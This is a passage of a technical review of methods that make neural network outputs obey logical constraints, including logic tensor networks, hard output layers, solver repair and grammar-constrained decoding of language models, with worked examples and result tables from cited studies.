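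### Evidence from two applications

Image interpretation is one of the most common uses of LTNs, according to *sLTN* (2026), which extends them to structured data. In *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration* (2026), Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra used an LTN to recognise kinds of animals that were missing from the training images. The network had a list of attributes for each kind, such as stripes. Its rules included "zebras are ungulates" and "similar images belong to the same class".

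The baseline network was trained only on the rule that images match their labels. Adding the other rules raised its accuracy on unseen animals from 60.2% to 71.0% but lowered its accuracy on familiar ones from 82.5% to 78.4%. The typical gain may be smaller, because in the paper's main results the full system averaged 67.8% on unseen animals over three runs. With a stronger image network, adding the rules raised accuracy on unseen animals from 72.3% to 82.4% and also slightly improved accuracy on familiar ones.

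This gain may not come entirely from the logic. Several of the rules came with their own network components, so removing a rule also removed part of the network. Manigrasso and colleagues also found that, with suitable operators, some of their rules become losses that other researchers already use without logic. In this application, an LTN is largely a convenient notation for designing a loss.

Adding rules can also make a model much worse. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, used the first events in a case's record to predict its outcome. Their four datasets were hospital records of sepsis patients, two sets of loan applications and a set of traffic fines. The rules, which can come from data mining or from experts, covered the order of events, waiting times and details such as a patient's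 age. The researchers trained on the earlier 80% of cases, tested on the rest and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

The table gives results for an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the network finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| F1 score | Sepsis | Loans 2012 | Loans 2017 | Traffic fines |
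|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.59 | 52.44 | 69.47 | 66.93 |
| LTN, labels only | 69.10 | 53.18 | 69.71 | 67.31 |
| LTN, labels and all rules | 18.79 | 45.00 | 66.27 | 46.35 |
| LTN, two-stage training | 75.82 | 57.25 | 70.67 | 68.20 |

With all the rules included, the network classified only 21% of the sepsis cases correctly. De Santis and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to vacuous satisfaction, in which the network raised its score by making rules trivially true instead of learning to predict outcomes.

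Their remedy has two stages. For the first five passes through the data, the labels have a weight of 0.8 and the rules 0.2. They then score each rule as s × e^(−λv), where s is its average truth value on validation data, v is the variance of that value and λ is 1 or 2. They discard the rules that score below a threshold and train for another 50 passes with the rest. The method beat ordinary training on all four datasets, although the gain on traffic fines was only about one point. The experiments don't separate the effect of the weights from that of discarding rules.

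The scoring formula gives the highest possible score to a rule whose "if" part is never true, because such a rule has an average of 1 and a variance of 0. The weights therefore have to protect against vacuous rules. The formula also favours rules that the network already satisfies, so a mandatory safety rule that the network often breaks could be among the first dropped, even though it most needs enforcing.

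In a further test, De Santis and colleagues added more cases that followed the rules. Such cases made up 4% of the sepsis training data but 32.3% of the test data. Two-stage training scored 89.96, against 73.26 for ordinary training. In the added cases, the rules agreed with the true outcome, which favours a network trained on those rules. De Santis and colleagues say their method ensures adherence to the constraints, but they report only accuracy and F1, which don't measure how often the predictions obeyed the rules.

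## Output layers that cannot violate a constraint

Semantic loss and logic tensor networks apply the constraint during training but do not check the final predictions. For every input, a hard output layer takes the network's outputs and returns an assignment that satisfies the constraint, provided such an assignment exists.

Choosing the right assignment is harder than satisfying the constraint. The car's rule permits five of the eight possible assignments, so a layer that returned "no pedestrian, no red light, go" for every image would never break it, even when there was a pedestrian in the road. To choose among the permitted assignments, designers can condition the network's probabilities on the constraint, correct the labels in a fixed order, or have a solver search for the nearest permitted assignment. These methods can produce different labels from the same network outputs, including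 for whether a pedestrian is present.

### Conditioning on the constraint

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaced a network's last layer with one that computes the probability of each complete assignment y for an input x:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(y) / Z(x)

The term q(y | x) is the probability of y before the constraint is applied. The term c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by it gives every forbidden assignment probability 0. Z(x) is the total probability of the permitted assignments under q, and dividing by it makes their probabilities sum to 1.

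In the car example, the outputs are 0.8 for pedestrian, 0.1 for red light and 0.4 for stop. Z is 0.508, the same probability of satisfaction that semantic loss uses.

| Permitted assignment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, red light, stop | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Pedestrian, no red light, stop | 0.288 | 0.567 |
| No pedestrian, red light, stop | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| No pedestrian, no red light, stop | 0.072 | 0.142 |
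| No pedestrian, no red light, go | 0.108 | 0.213 |

Conditioning raises the probability of "stop" from 0.4 to 0.787, the sum of the rows in which the car stops. It also lowers the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.8 to 0.630, because ruling out "pedestrian" together with "go" makes each less likely. The layer returns the most probable permitted assignment, which is "pedestrian, no red light, stop".

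This outcome depends on the probabilities the network outputs. If they had been 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.1 for red light and 0.3 for stop, the most likely permitted assignment would be "no pedestrian, no red light, go". Its probability before rescaling would be 0.252, compared with 0.162 for "pedestrian, no red light, stop". The layer would then output "no pedestrian" even though the network had detected one, and the car would keep driving.

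The layer has to search for the most likely complete assignment because rounding each label separately could break the constraint again. For example, if exactly one of three lamps must be lit and each has a conditioned probability of one third, rounding would leave all three unlit.

Conditioning also solves part of the independence problem. For the traffic light hidden by glare, where exactly one of two lamps must be on, conditioning rules out the two forbidden combinations and gives red alone and green alone a probability of 0.5 each, as the image justifies. Ahmed and colleagues also allowed q to be more flexible than a product of independent outputs. For example, q can be a weighted mixture of several such products, which lets it represent correlations that appear in the data but not in the constraint.

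When the network is trained through the layer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct assignment's probability after conditioning, which equals −log q(y | x) + log Z(x). If the outputs are independent, the first term is the usual loss and the second is semantic loss with its sign reversed. If the correct answer for the car is "pedestrian, no red light, stop", the loss is 1.24 − 0.68 = 0.57, allowing for rounding. Xu and colleagues added semantic loss to the usual loss, but conditioning subtracts it, so training does not reward the network for avoiding forbidden assignments, which the layer will remove anyway.

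Ahmed and colleagues repeated the 2018 path and sushi experiments with their layer, and all its outputs were valid. It got 37.6% of the paths entirely correct, compared with 28.5% for semantic loss, and 20.8% of the sushi rankings, compared with 15.0%.

They also compared their layer with an older one that guarantees the constraints are satisfied. The 12 datasets had hierarchical labels, such as gene functions, where each label implies the more general one above it. Their layer got more predictions entirely right on 11 datasets and about as many on the other. On images of microalgae, it got 58.7% entirely right, compared with 48.2% for the older layer. Since both layers always satisfied the constraints, the gap comes from how well each one picks among the permitted assignments.

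### Correcting labels in a fixed order

Ordered correction goes through the labels one at a time instead of comparing complete assignments. It changes a label only if the network's value would conflict with the values the layer has already set. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz developed an early version in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021). In *CCN+* (2024), Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extended the approach to all of propositional logic and adapted the training loss to the new layer. They tested it on 19 datasets, including one about autonomous driving, and report that it outperformed both ordinary networks and the best earlier methods.

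CCN+ keeps each output within an interval that depends on the outputs before it. Suppose the order is pedestrian, red light, stop. The layer leaves pedestrian at 0.8 and red light at 0.1. It then raises stop from 0.4 to 0.8, because a rule's conclusion must score at least as high as its condition. The result is "pedestrian, no red light, stop".

Before the layer can run, a preparatory step has to ensure that the values chosen for earlier labels always leave a permitted value for later ones. Suppose engineers add the rule "if another car is following too closely, do not stop", and "close follower" comes before "stop" in the order. If the layer accepted both a pedestrian and a close follower, no value of "stop" would satisfy both rules. The preparatory step therefore works backwards from the last label and combines the two rules about "stop" into an extra rule that doesn't mention it: "there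 is no pedestrian or there is no close follower".

The two braking rules look sensible, but the rule derived from them is false, because a real road can have both a pedestrian and a close follower. When the network detects both, the layer deletes whichever comes later in the order.

Konathala and colleagues' CASPER layer follows the same procedure but also handles labels with many possible values, such as the colour of a light. If the highest-scoring value is permitted, CASPER keeps it. Otherwise, it adjusts the scores until a permitted value scores highest. Suppose a light has to be red, but the network outputs 0.3 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.2 for amber. CASPER averages the scores for red and green and separates them by a small margin, here 0.01, which gives 0.405 for red and 0.395 for green.

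Konathala and colleagues proved that this adjustment always selects the permitted value with the highest original score. The adjusted scores are useful for training, but they are not reliable probabilities. In the car example, CASPER would set the score for stop to just above 0.5, however high the score for pedestrian was.

The order in which the layer processes variables can change the answer. If it processes stop first, nothing yet restricts the value, so it accepts "go". When it reaches pedestrian, only "no" is compatible with "go", so it overrides the network's output of 0.8. The result, "no pedestrian, no red light, go", also satisfies the formula. The proof that CASPER always satisfies the constraints covers every order, so engineers cannot use it to choose a safe one.

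A plausible default for ordering the labels would work badly for the car's rule. When Buleshnyi and colleagues ran CCN+, they put the labels that occur in the most clauses first, where a clause is a bracketed group of terms joined by "or". The car's rule can be written as two clauses. Stop occurs in both and each other label in only one, so stop would come first.

### Repair by a solver

Buleshnyi and colleagues define repair as replacing the network's prediction with the nearest permitted output. For yes-or-no labels, this is the permitted output that changes the fewest labels. An optimisation solver processes all the labels together and finds this output exactly, without any change to the network.

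In the car example, stopping the car and deleting the pedestrian each take one change, so a solver that minimizes the number of changes can return either. The result may depend only on how the program breaks ties.

Giving each change a penalty can break the tie. If a label has probability p of being true, a natural penalty for changing it from yes to no is ln(p / (1 − p)), which grows with the network's confidence. Removing the pedestrian then has a penalty of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, while changing "go" to "stop" has a penalty of only ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so the solver chooses "stop". When the outputs are independent, this weighted repair always agrees with conditioning, because the changes with the lowest total penalty produce the most likely permitted assignment.

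Weighted repair therefore has the same weakness as conditioning. With outputs of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, both methods change the prediction to no pedestrian. Ordered correction keeps the pedestrian if pedestrian and red light come before stop, because only stop can then change. This rule's formula does not specify that the car should adapt its action to what it detects and not the reverse, but a good order does.

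### Valid paths and optimal paths

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The network receives an image of the terrain and must output the route with the lowest total weight from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Each square has a weight, ranging from 0.8 for grass to 9.2 for water. A route is valid if it is connected, stays on the grid and reaches the goal. The constraint allows a route to revisit a square, so the researchers removed any loops before scoring. They trained each model on 10,000 maps, tested it on 1,000 and averaged the results of five runs.

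| Share of test maps (%) | 12×12, valid | 12×12, optimal | 30×30, valid | 30×30, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a layer | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CASPER during training and use | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| CASPER added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER removed after training | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

On the large maps, every path was valid with the layer, but only 12.1% were optimal, which is still more than twice the share without it. The other exact methods in the comparison, including CCN+ and the conditioning layer, exceeded the time limit on these maps.

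The layer also removed a useful warning, since an invalid path had shown that the network had failed. Without the layer, about four in five of the valid paths on the large maps were optimal. With it, 88% of all paths were valid but not optimal, and they looked the same in form as the correct ones. Engineers can keep the warning by recording each prediction that the layer has to change.

On 12×12 maps, Ahmed and colleagues found that when their layer's path differed from the correct one, it usually had almost the same total weight, so it may still be useful. The layer reproduced the correct path exactly in 78.2% of cases, which suggests that CASPER's main advantage over conditioning is speed rather than accuracy.

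Other symbolic components could also achieve better results than CASPER on these maps. In some methods, the network estimates only the cost of each square, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route. Konathala and colleagues excluded these methods because the algorithm then does the optimisation, but they describe them as a strong alternative for this particular task.

The benefit of the guarantee varied on two other tasks. With CASPER, a neural solver completed 66.0% of Sudoku boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for the best competing method. After a conventional logic program checked and completed the boards, the gap narrowed to 84.7% versus 81.0%. When adding two 100-digit numbers from images of their digits, CASPER was right 13.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for a method that does not guarantee that its outputs satisfy the constraints.

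### What the network learns from the layer

In the last row of the Warcraft table, the layer was used during training and then removed. On 12×12 maps, 60.5% of the paths were valid, slightly fewer than for a network trained without the layer. On 30×30 maps, 9.4% were valid, compared with 6.4% for the network trained without it. Adding CASPER to an already trained network worked nearly as well as including it from the start. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from correcting outputs, and the network itself learns little of the constraint.

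Semantic loss acts on the network's raw outputs, and it made the network's own paths on the 4-by-4 grid valid about ten times as often. With a hard layer, the loss depends on the corrected output, so a network can reach a low loss while its raw output breaks the constraint.

CASPER also blocks part of the training signal. When it averages two scores, as with red and green above, the difference between them gets no gradient, so training can only move them together. Konathala and colleagues restored the missing signal by penalising the distance between the raw and corrected scores, which raised the share of optimal paths by about one percentage point on both map sizes. The penalty also pulls the raw scores towards permitted values, but when the layer was removed, the network still broke the constraint about as often as it did without the penalty.

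Engineers can add such a layer to an existing network without retraining it. *PiShield*, by Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, provides software for doing this, for using the layer during training, or for both. But if a software update or a fault disables the layer, there is no reason to expect the network to satisfy the constraint by itself, even if it was trained with the layer throughout.

### Learning a constraint from examples

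A network can also learn a constraint from training examples that all satisfy it, without being given the formula. Buleshnyi and colleagues used NeSySy, their generator of artificial tasks, to compare this approach with hard layers. In their main experiments, a model predicted 15 yes-or-no labels from ten numbers. The constraints were random formulas whose clauses each linked three labels.

The model that learned only from examples has two parts. An ordinary network first estimates a probability for each label separately. A second network then sets the labels one at a time, taking into account those it has already set. It keeps the three most promising partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete answer.

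The table shows the change in the share of entirely correct predictions compared with the ordinary network, followed by the share of predictions that broke the constraint. CCN+ and solver repair never broke it.

| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequence model | Violations, ordinary network | Violations, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
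| 3 | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Solver repair was consistently more accurate than CCN+, whose effect was hardly distinguishable from zero. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that CCN+ is less accurate because it corrects one label at a time, whereas the solver finds the nearest permitted output overall. The sequence model was the most accurate in every setting and rarely broke a constraint it had never been shown.

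The task design probably favoured both winners. The researchers generated the correct answers with a network, then used the solver to move any that broke the formula to the nearest permitted output. Solver repair applied the same operation to the predictions, so it partly repeated the process that produced the answers, an advantage CCN+ did not have.

The sequence model had few label combinations to learn. With two clauses per label, 3,000 generated examples contained only about 75 different combinations, and with four clauses per label, only about 15. A model can avoid most violations on such data by reproducing combinations from training. That would not work for routes on a large map, where most correct answers never appear in the training data.

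Every method helped less as training data increased. For two clauses per label, solver repair improved accuracy by 5.3% with 80 training examples and by 1.7% with 16,000. The sequence model's gain fell from 8.4% to 3.9%, and CCN+ went from a gain of 0.8% to a loss of 1.3%.

Even so, the sequence model does not guarantee that its predictions satisfy the constraints. A violation rate of 1.1%, or about one prediction in 90, would be unacceptable for drug combinations. Buleshnyi and colleagues propose using a solver to repair the sequence model's predictions, which would remove the remaining violations and keep most of the accuracy.

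### Constraints on numbers

The same choices arise when the outputs are quantities, such as a speed or a dose. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer is the numerical counterpart of CCN+. It goes through the outputs in a fixed order and moves any number outside its permitted range to the nearest boundary. In the NeSySy experiments, the layer made predictions less accurate than having no layer, while solver repair made them slightly more accurate.

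If the constraints are all linear equations and inequalities that must hold together, the permitted outputs form a single region without gaps or dents. *T-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the network's output and repeatedly corrects a badly violated inequality until any remaining violations are within a small tolerance. The equations hold throughout, but the inequalities hold only once the process has converged. The method does not always find the nearest permitted point, but on average it moves the output at most √5 (about 2.2) times as far as necessary.

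Rules with "or" are harder because they can split the permitted outputs into separate regions. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) illustrates this with two rules that together allow any number from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. If the network outputs 4.5, the nearest permitted number is 3. Standard layers for this kind of optimisation need a region without gaps, but filling the gap between 3 and 7 would make 4.5 acceptable.

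Pal and Li avoid this by adding a second dimension before they fill the gap. They give each permitted number a height equal to its distance from 4.5, so 3 has a height of 1.5 and 7 has a height of 2.5. Filling the gap now adds only points on or above the line between these two points. The lowest point of the filled shape is still at 3, so the layer outputs 3.

To guarantee valid outputs, the layer must process every combination of the rules' options, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. A version that handles each rule separately needs less computation but can return outputs that break the rules. The guarantee also requires the solver to return a corner of the filled shape, because if two corners are equally low, the solver could otherwise return a point between them, which may be forbidden.

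Pal and Li tested the layer on identifying blood cell types from gene activity, using a standard dataset. Their rules had the form "if these marker genes are active, at least one of these cell types must have a high probability". For some cells, the active rules contradicted one another, so the layer passed the network's output through unchanged. Pal and Li excluded these cells when they measured rule satisfaction.

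On the remaining cells, the full version always satisfied the rules. It also improved classification when training data were scarce. With more data, the network without rules became the most accurate, but it broke the rules far more often. A method that chose randomly among the options the rules allowed also satisfied most of the rules but classified the cells poorly.

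## Grammar-constrained decoding of language models

The output layers described so far receive all of a network's outputs at once and can compare complete assignments before returning one. A language model instead generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A program called the decoder picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The decoder may pick at random according to the probabilities or, in greedy decoding, always pick the most probable token. Generation ends when the decoder picks an end token or reaches a length limit.

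Before each pick, the token mask leaves available only the tokens that can still lead to a permitted text. The decoder then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, α, so that they add up to 1:

masked probability of a token = p(token) / α if it is available, 0 otherwise

Suppose a car's language model has to answer with either `{"action": "stop"}` or `{"action": "go"}`, which are objects in JSON, a common data format. After generating `{"action": "`, the model might assign probabilities of 0.3 to "stop", 0.1 to "go" and 0.6 to "brake". The mask removes "brake", so the remaining probability α is 0.4, and dividing by α gives 0.75 for "stop" and 0.25 for "go". Semantic probabilistic layers do the same calculation for a complete assignment, whereas a mask does it only for the next token.

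### Turning a grammar into a mask

For a simple pattern, such as "one or more digits", a finite-state automaton determines which tokens can come next. The automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a character, and it follows one arrow for each character of the text. A token is allowed if its characters lead to a state from which the pattern can still be completed. Software can list the allowed tokens for every state in advance.

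A finite-state automaton cannot keep track of arbitrarily deep nesting of brackets. Context-free grammars can describe such nesting, so they suit JSON and the syntax of programming languages. Checking text against one requires either a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record the structures still open, or a parser that keeps an equivalent record. If the constraint is a JSON schema, which lists the fields an object must have and their types, software first converts the schema into a grammar.

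Speed is the main difficulty. *GRID* (2026), which applies masks to database queries, notes that a naive method reparses the whole text for every candidate token at every step. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would then require 50,000 parses for each token written. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) describes how current grammar engines avoid this. XGrammar compiles the grammar beforehand into a form that yields masks quickly, while Formatron and llguidance derive each mask from a parser that advances with the text.

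Compiling the permitted patterns in advance works less well if they keep changing. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, had this problem with sLua, their simplified version of the scripting language Lua, because the permitted names depend on the program so far. Their decoder draws a token from the model, checks only that token, and draws another if it is invalid. A good code model usually proposes a valid token first, so few checks are needed. The method produced 7.6 tokens a second, compared with 2.0 and 1.5 for two methods that compile each pattern and 18.9 with no constraint.

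### Tokens that do not match grammar symbols

A grammar's basic symbols are units such as a number, a name or an operator, but a language model's tokens are strings of characters that may not begin or end where those units do. Engines therefore treat each token as a string of bytes and check it piece by piece.

Some tokens are shorter than a symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the operator "bvand", which a model may begin by writing "b" and then "v". The parser does not advance until the operator is complete. Only the lexer, which groups characters into symbols, narrows the possible operators to "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor".

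Some tokens cross the boundary between two patterns in the grammar. In sLua scripts, `({` can be a single token, although `(` ends one pattern and `{` begins the next. A checker that looks only at the start of a token could accept one with an invalid ending. The sLua decoder uses token healing, which lets the last token of a pattern run past the boundary and then requires the next pattern to match the extra characters.

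Numbers are also a problem because the pattern "one or more digits" still matches after each additional digit, so it doesn't determine where the number ends. Li, Rahili and Zhao add to the pattern the character that must follow the number, such as a closing bracket. The language model then ends the number by writing that character.

### What a mask guarantees

If the engine is exact, every completed text belongs to the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that this does not guarantee termination or that a generated program does the right thing. For example, a model controlling a car could output the valid JSON `{"action": "go"}` when there is a pedestrian in front of the car.

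A mask ensures that the text can still be completed, but not that the model will complete it. If the grammar permits a string of any length, the model can keep adding characters without ever closing the quotation marks. When the decoder reaches its length limit, it returns an unfinished object that does not parse. In a comment Willison quotes in *OpenAI structured outputs*, Ted Sanders of OpenAI described such failures as rarer than ordinary formatting errors but more catastrophic, because a confused model can print technically valid output until the limit, which the user pays for. This cannot happen if the grammar permits only a few fixed texts, like the two answers about the car.

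### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking can also change the relative probabilities of permitted texts. Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes five bits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each step. The grammar permits 17 of the 32 possible strings: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The correct target distribution is the model's distribution over whole texts conditioned on the constraint, as in semantic probabilistic layers for assignments. It keeps the model's relative preferences among the permitted texts. The model gives every string a probability of 1/32, so each permitted string should have a probability of (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17.

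| Probability | 00000 | Each string starting with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a mask | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Target | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| Token mask | 1/2 | 1/32 |

At the first step, both 0 and 1 can lead to a permitted string, so the mask removes neither and the decoder picks 0 half the time. After picking 0, it has to write 0 at every later step, so it produces 00000 in half of all runs instead of one in 17.

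In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that masking divides the original probability of a permitted text by the product of the values of α at each step. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16 and the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string starting with 1, α is always 1, so its probability doesn't change. Masking therefore favours texts with steps where the grammar forbids most of what the model would have written.

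The exact correction multiplies each available token's probability by its expected future grammaticality, which is the probability that the unmasked model would go on to produce a permitted text. After a first 0, the model has to write four more zeros, which has probability 1/16. After a first 1, every continuation is permitted. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1, which rescale to the correct 1/17 and 16/17. For a real language model, computing expected future grammaticality exactly is intractable because it requires summing over all possible continuations.

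### Resampling, backtracking and learned corrections

The simplest way to sample exactly from the target distribution is to generate whole texts without a mask and discard the invalid ones, but this may take a great many attempts if valid texts are rare. The ASAp method reduces the waste by recording dead ends and making them less likely in later samples. The first sample benefits little because ASAp has not yet found the dead ends.

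Backtracking can correct a mistake within a single text. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who needs a function that calculates the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The code model assigns a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", which that version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, "linalg.matrix_rank", and only 0.20% to "matrix_power", which calculates something else. The mask allows the first token "matrix" because "matrix_power" also begins with it. After "matrix_", the model assigns 99.59% to "rank", but the mask blocks that token. The decoder cannot go back and change the beginning, so masking produces "matrix_power" 57.70% of the time.

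When AdapTrack detects that "rank" is forbidden, it recalculates the probability of having started with "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. The decoder keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.91%, and otherwise deletes it and starts again with another token. Li and colleagues prove that this procedure preserves the model's relative preferences among the texts the search has explored.

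One test of AdapTrack used 1,000 code files from GitHub, in which a model had to predict the next call to the TensorFlow library. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B was right in 21.7% of cases without a mask, 35.6% with a mask and 49.3% with AdapTrack. On a related set of artificial tasks, AdapTrack needed about 20% more model runs than masking for the library's old version and about 60% more for the new version, where the models' first choices were usually invalid.

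Özgü and colleagues estimate future grammaticality with a small learned model, SHIM. For each grammar, they generated 1,000 texts without a mask and recorded the parser state, the lexer state and the token at every step, along with whether the finished text parsed. SHIM learns to predict from these three features whether the text will parse. During generation, it multiplies each allowed token's probability by its prediction for that token. The mask still removes every invalid token, so the guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor.

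The researchers compared the methods on 14 small grammars using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The simpler version of SHIM, a logistic regression, had an average divergence from the target of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for masking and 0.35 for ASAp. It took 2.5 seconds per text, while masking took 3.0 and ASAp 16.6. Removing the parser and lexer states roughly tripled the divergence. ASAp may have done badly because the researchers limited it to 100 samples per grammar, but on a full grammar for database queries it took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

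SHIM was less consistent on database queries. The researchers tested only four, and plain masking was closer to the target on the one that combined two tables. They measured closeness to the language model's own probabilities, not whether the outputs were correct. This kind of correction helps only to the extent that the model already assigns higher probability to correct answers.

### The effect of a required format on answers

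A required format can make answers worse even if the mask preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. Every permitted answer about the car starts with `{"action": "`, so forcing those characters raises the probability of both answers by the same factor. But a model that would normally have started with an explanation must now generate its answer after an opening to which it assigned a low probability.

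Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 when the reply must be a JSON object with a single "answer" field. With a mask, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote a draft without a mask and then produced the JSON with that draft in its context, it correctly answered 14. They call this method draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The draft makes the required format more probable before the mask applies and lets the model work out the answer before writing the JSON.

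They tested the method on six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four benchmarks of mathematics and logic. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the required format. Average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5% with a draft. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, they also measured how often the answers were correct without a mask:

| Correct answers on MATH500 (%) | Plain prompt, no mask | Format in prompt, no mask | Format in prompt, mask | Draft, then mask |
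|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute this second drop to the low probability of the tokens that the mask forces. However, the drop may also occur because a format with only an answer field prevents the model from writing out its working, which it can do without a mask. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but testing a format with a field for working before the answer could help. Drafts recovered much of the loss, but every model still scored 4 to 19 points lower than it did with a plain prompt.

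A draft adds a second round of generation to every request. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model to work within a particular grammar, without using correct answers. For each input, the model generates four outputs that the grammar permits. A frozen copy of the original model scores each one by its probability without the mask and by how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

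The researchers compared this method with greedy decoding and with beam search, which develops several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. All three methods used the same grammars. The tasks were translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and listing the people, places and organisations in a text. The maximum score is 100, and higher scores are better.

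| Model and method | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, greedy | 34.2 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| 1B, beam search | 39.0 | 38.5 | 59.0 |
| 1B, GrammarRL | 57.0 | 39.4 | 57.8 |
| 8B, greedy | 61.1 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| 8B, beam search | 63.2 | 51.2 | 85.7 |
| 8B, GrammarRL | 75.4 | 56.0 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat greedy decoding in all nine combinations of task and model size, by 9.8 points on average. Generation took no longer after training, but each new grammar requires a new training run. Both parts of the training score were necessary. When the 8B model trained only on reconstructing the input, its result on names fell to 59.7. Training also adapts a model to the task in general, so the gains do not show how much the grammar had hurt performance.

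### Code constraints that are stricter than the language

A program can satisfy a grammar and still fail to compile because it multiplies a word by a number or calls a function that does not exist. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) extended masks to cover such errors in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks the type of each value. They reported that the constraint more than halved compilation errors and consistently increased the share of programs that worked.

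Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested the same method and found the opposite effect on working programs. They ran the same six models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, ten times each at three levels of randomness on 159 programming problems. They also tested two of the models on another 390 problems. A program counted as working if it passed all its tests, and generation counted as failed if it reached 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

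Programs worked more often without the constraint in every setting, although the difference was not statistically significant in two of them. At the lowest randomness, Qwen-2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the 159 problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The constraint helped weaker models write programs that compiled, particularly at high randomness, but this did not lead to more working programs.

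Biagiola and colleagues explain the result by comparing three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those that are valid in the target language, and those the constrainer permits. A constrainer is complete if it permits every valid program. The TypeScript constrainer is incomplete because it doesn't support several ordinary features, including calls to functions defined later in the file. It would have rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without the constraint.

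In one example, the model was about to call "isPalindrome", a function it normally defined further down. Because the function was not yet defined, the constrainer blocked the rest of the name after "is", and the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model made the same substitution and then looped until it reached the time or token limit.

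The researchers then trained the models to write programs that the constrainer accepts. Qwen's success rate with the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without it. The smallest model's success rates with and without the constraint became almost equal, but mainly because its unconstrained rate fell.

To test the explanation more directly, they used TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they could write a complete grammar. They then removed single features from the grammar. One change forbade the optional space before an equals sign, although that space does not change a file's meaning.

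| Output identical to the reference (%) | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 32B | Qwen-3-Coder 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grammar | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most and made no difference to the largest, which rarely made syntax errors without it. When the grammar forbade one space, 97% of the largest model's attempts ran out of time or tokens. Forbidding comments did no harm. The harm from forbidding a feature therefore depends on how often the model would have used it, not on how important it is in the language.

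AdapTrack's results suggest that the decoder causes part of the damage in TypeScript. Li and colleagues used the same type constrainer after fixing several bugs. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 65.4% of the 159 problems without the constraint, 64.2% with ordinary masking and 69.2% with backtracking. Backtracking lets the model abandon a beginning such as "is", but the constrainer can still reject valid programs.

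### Programs that cannot crash

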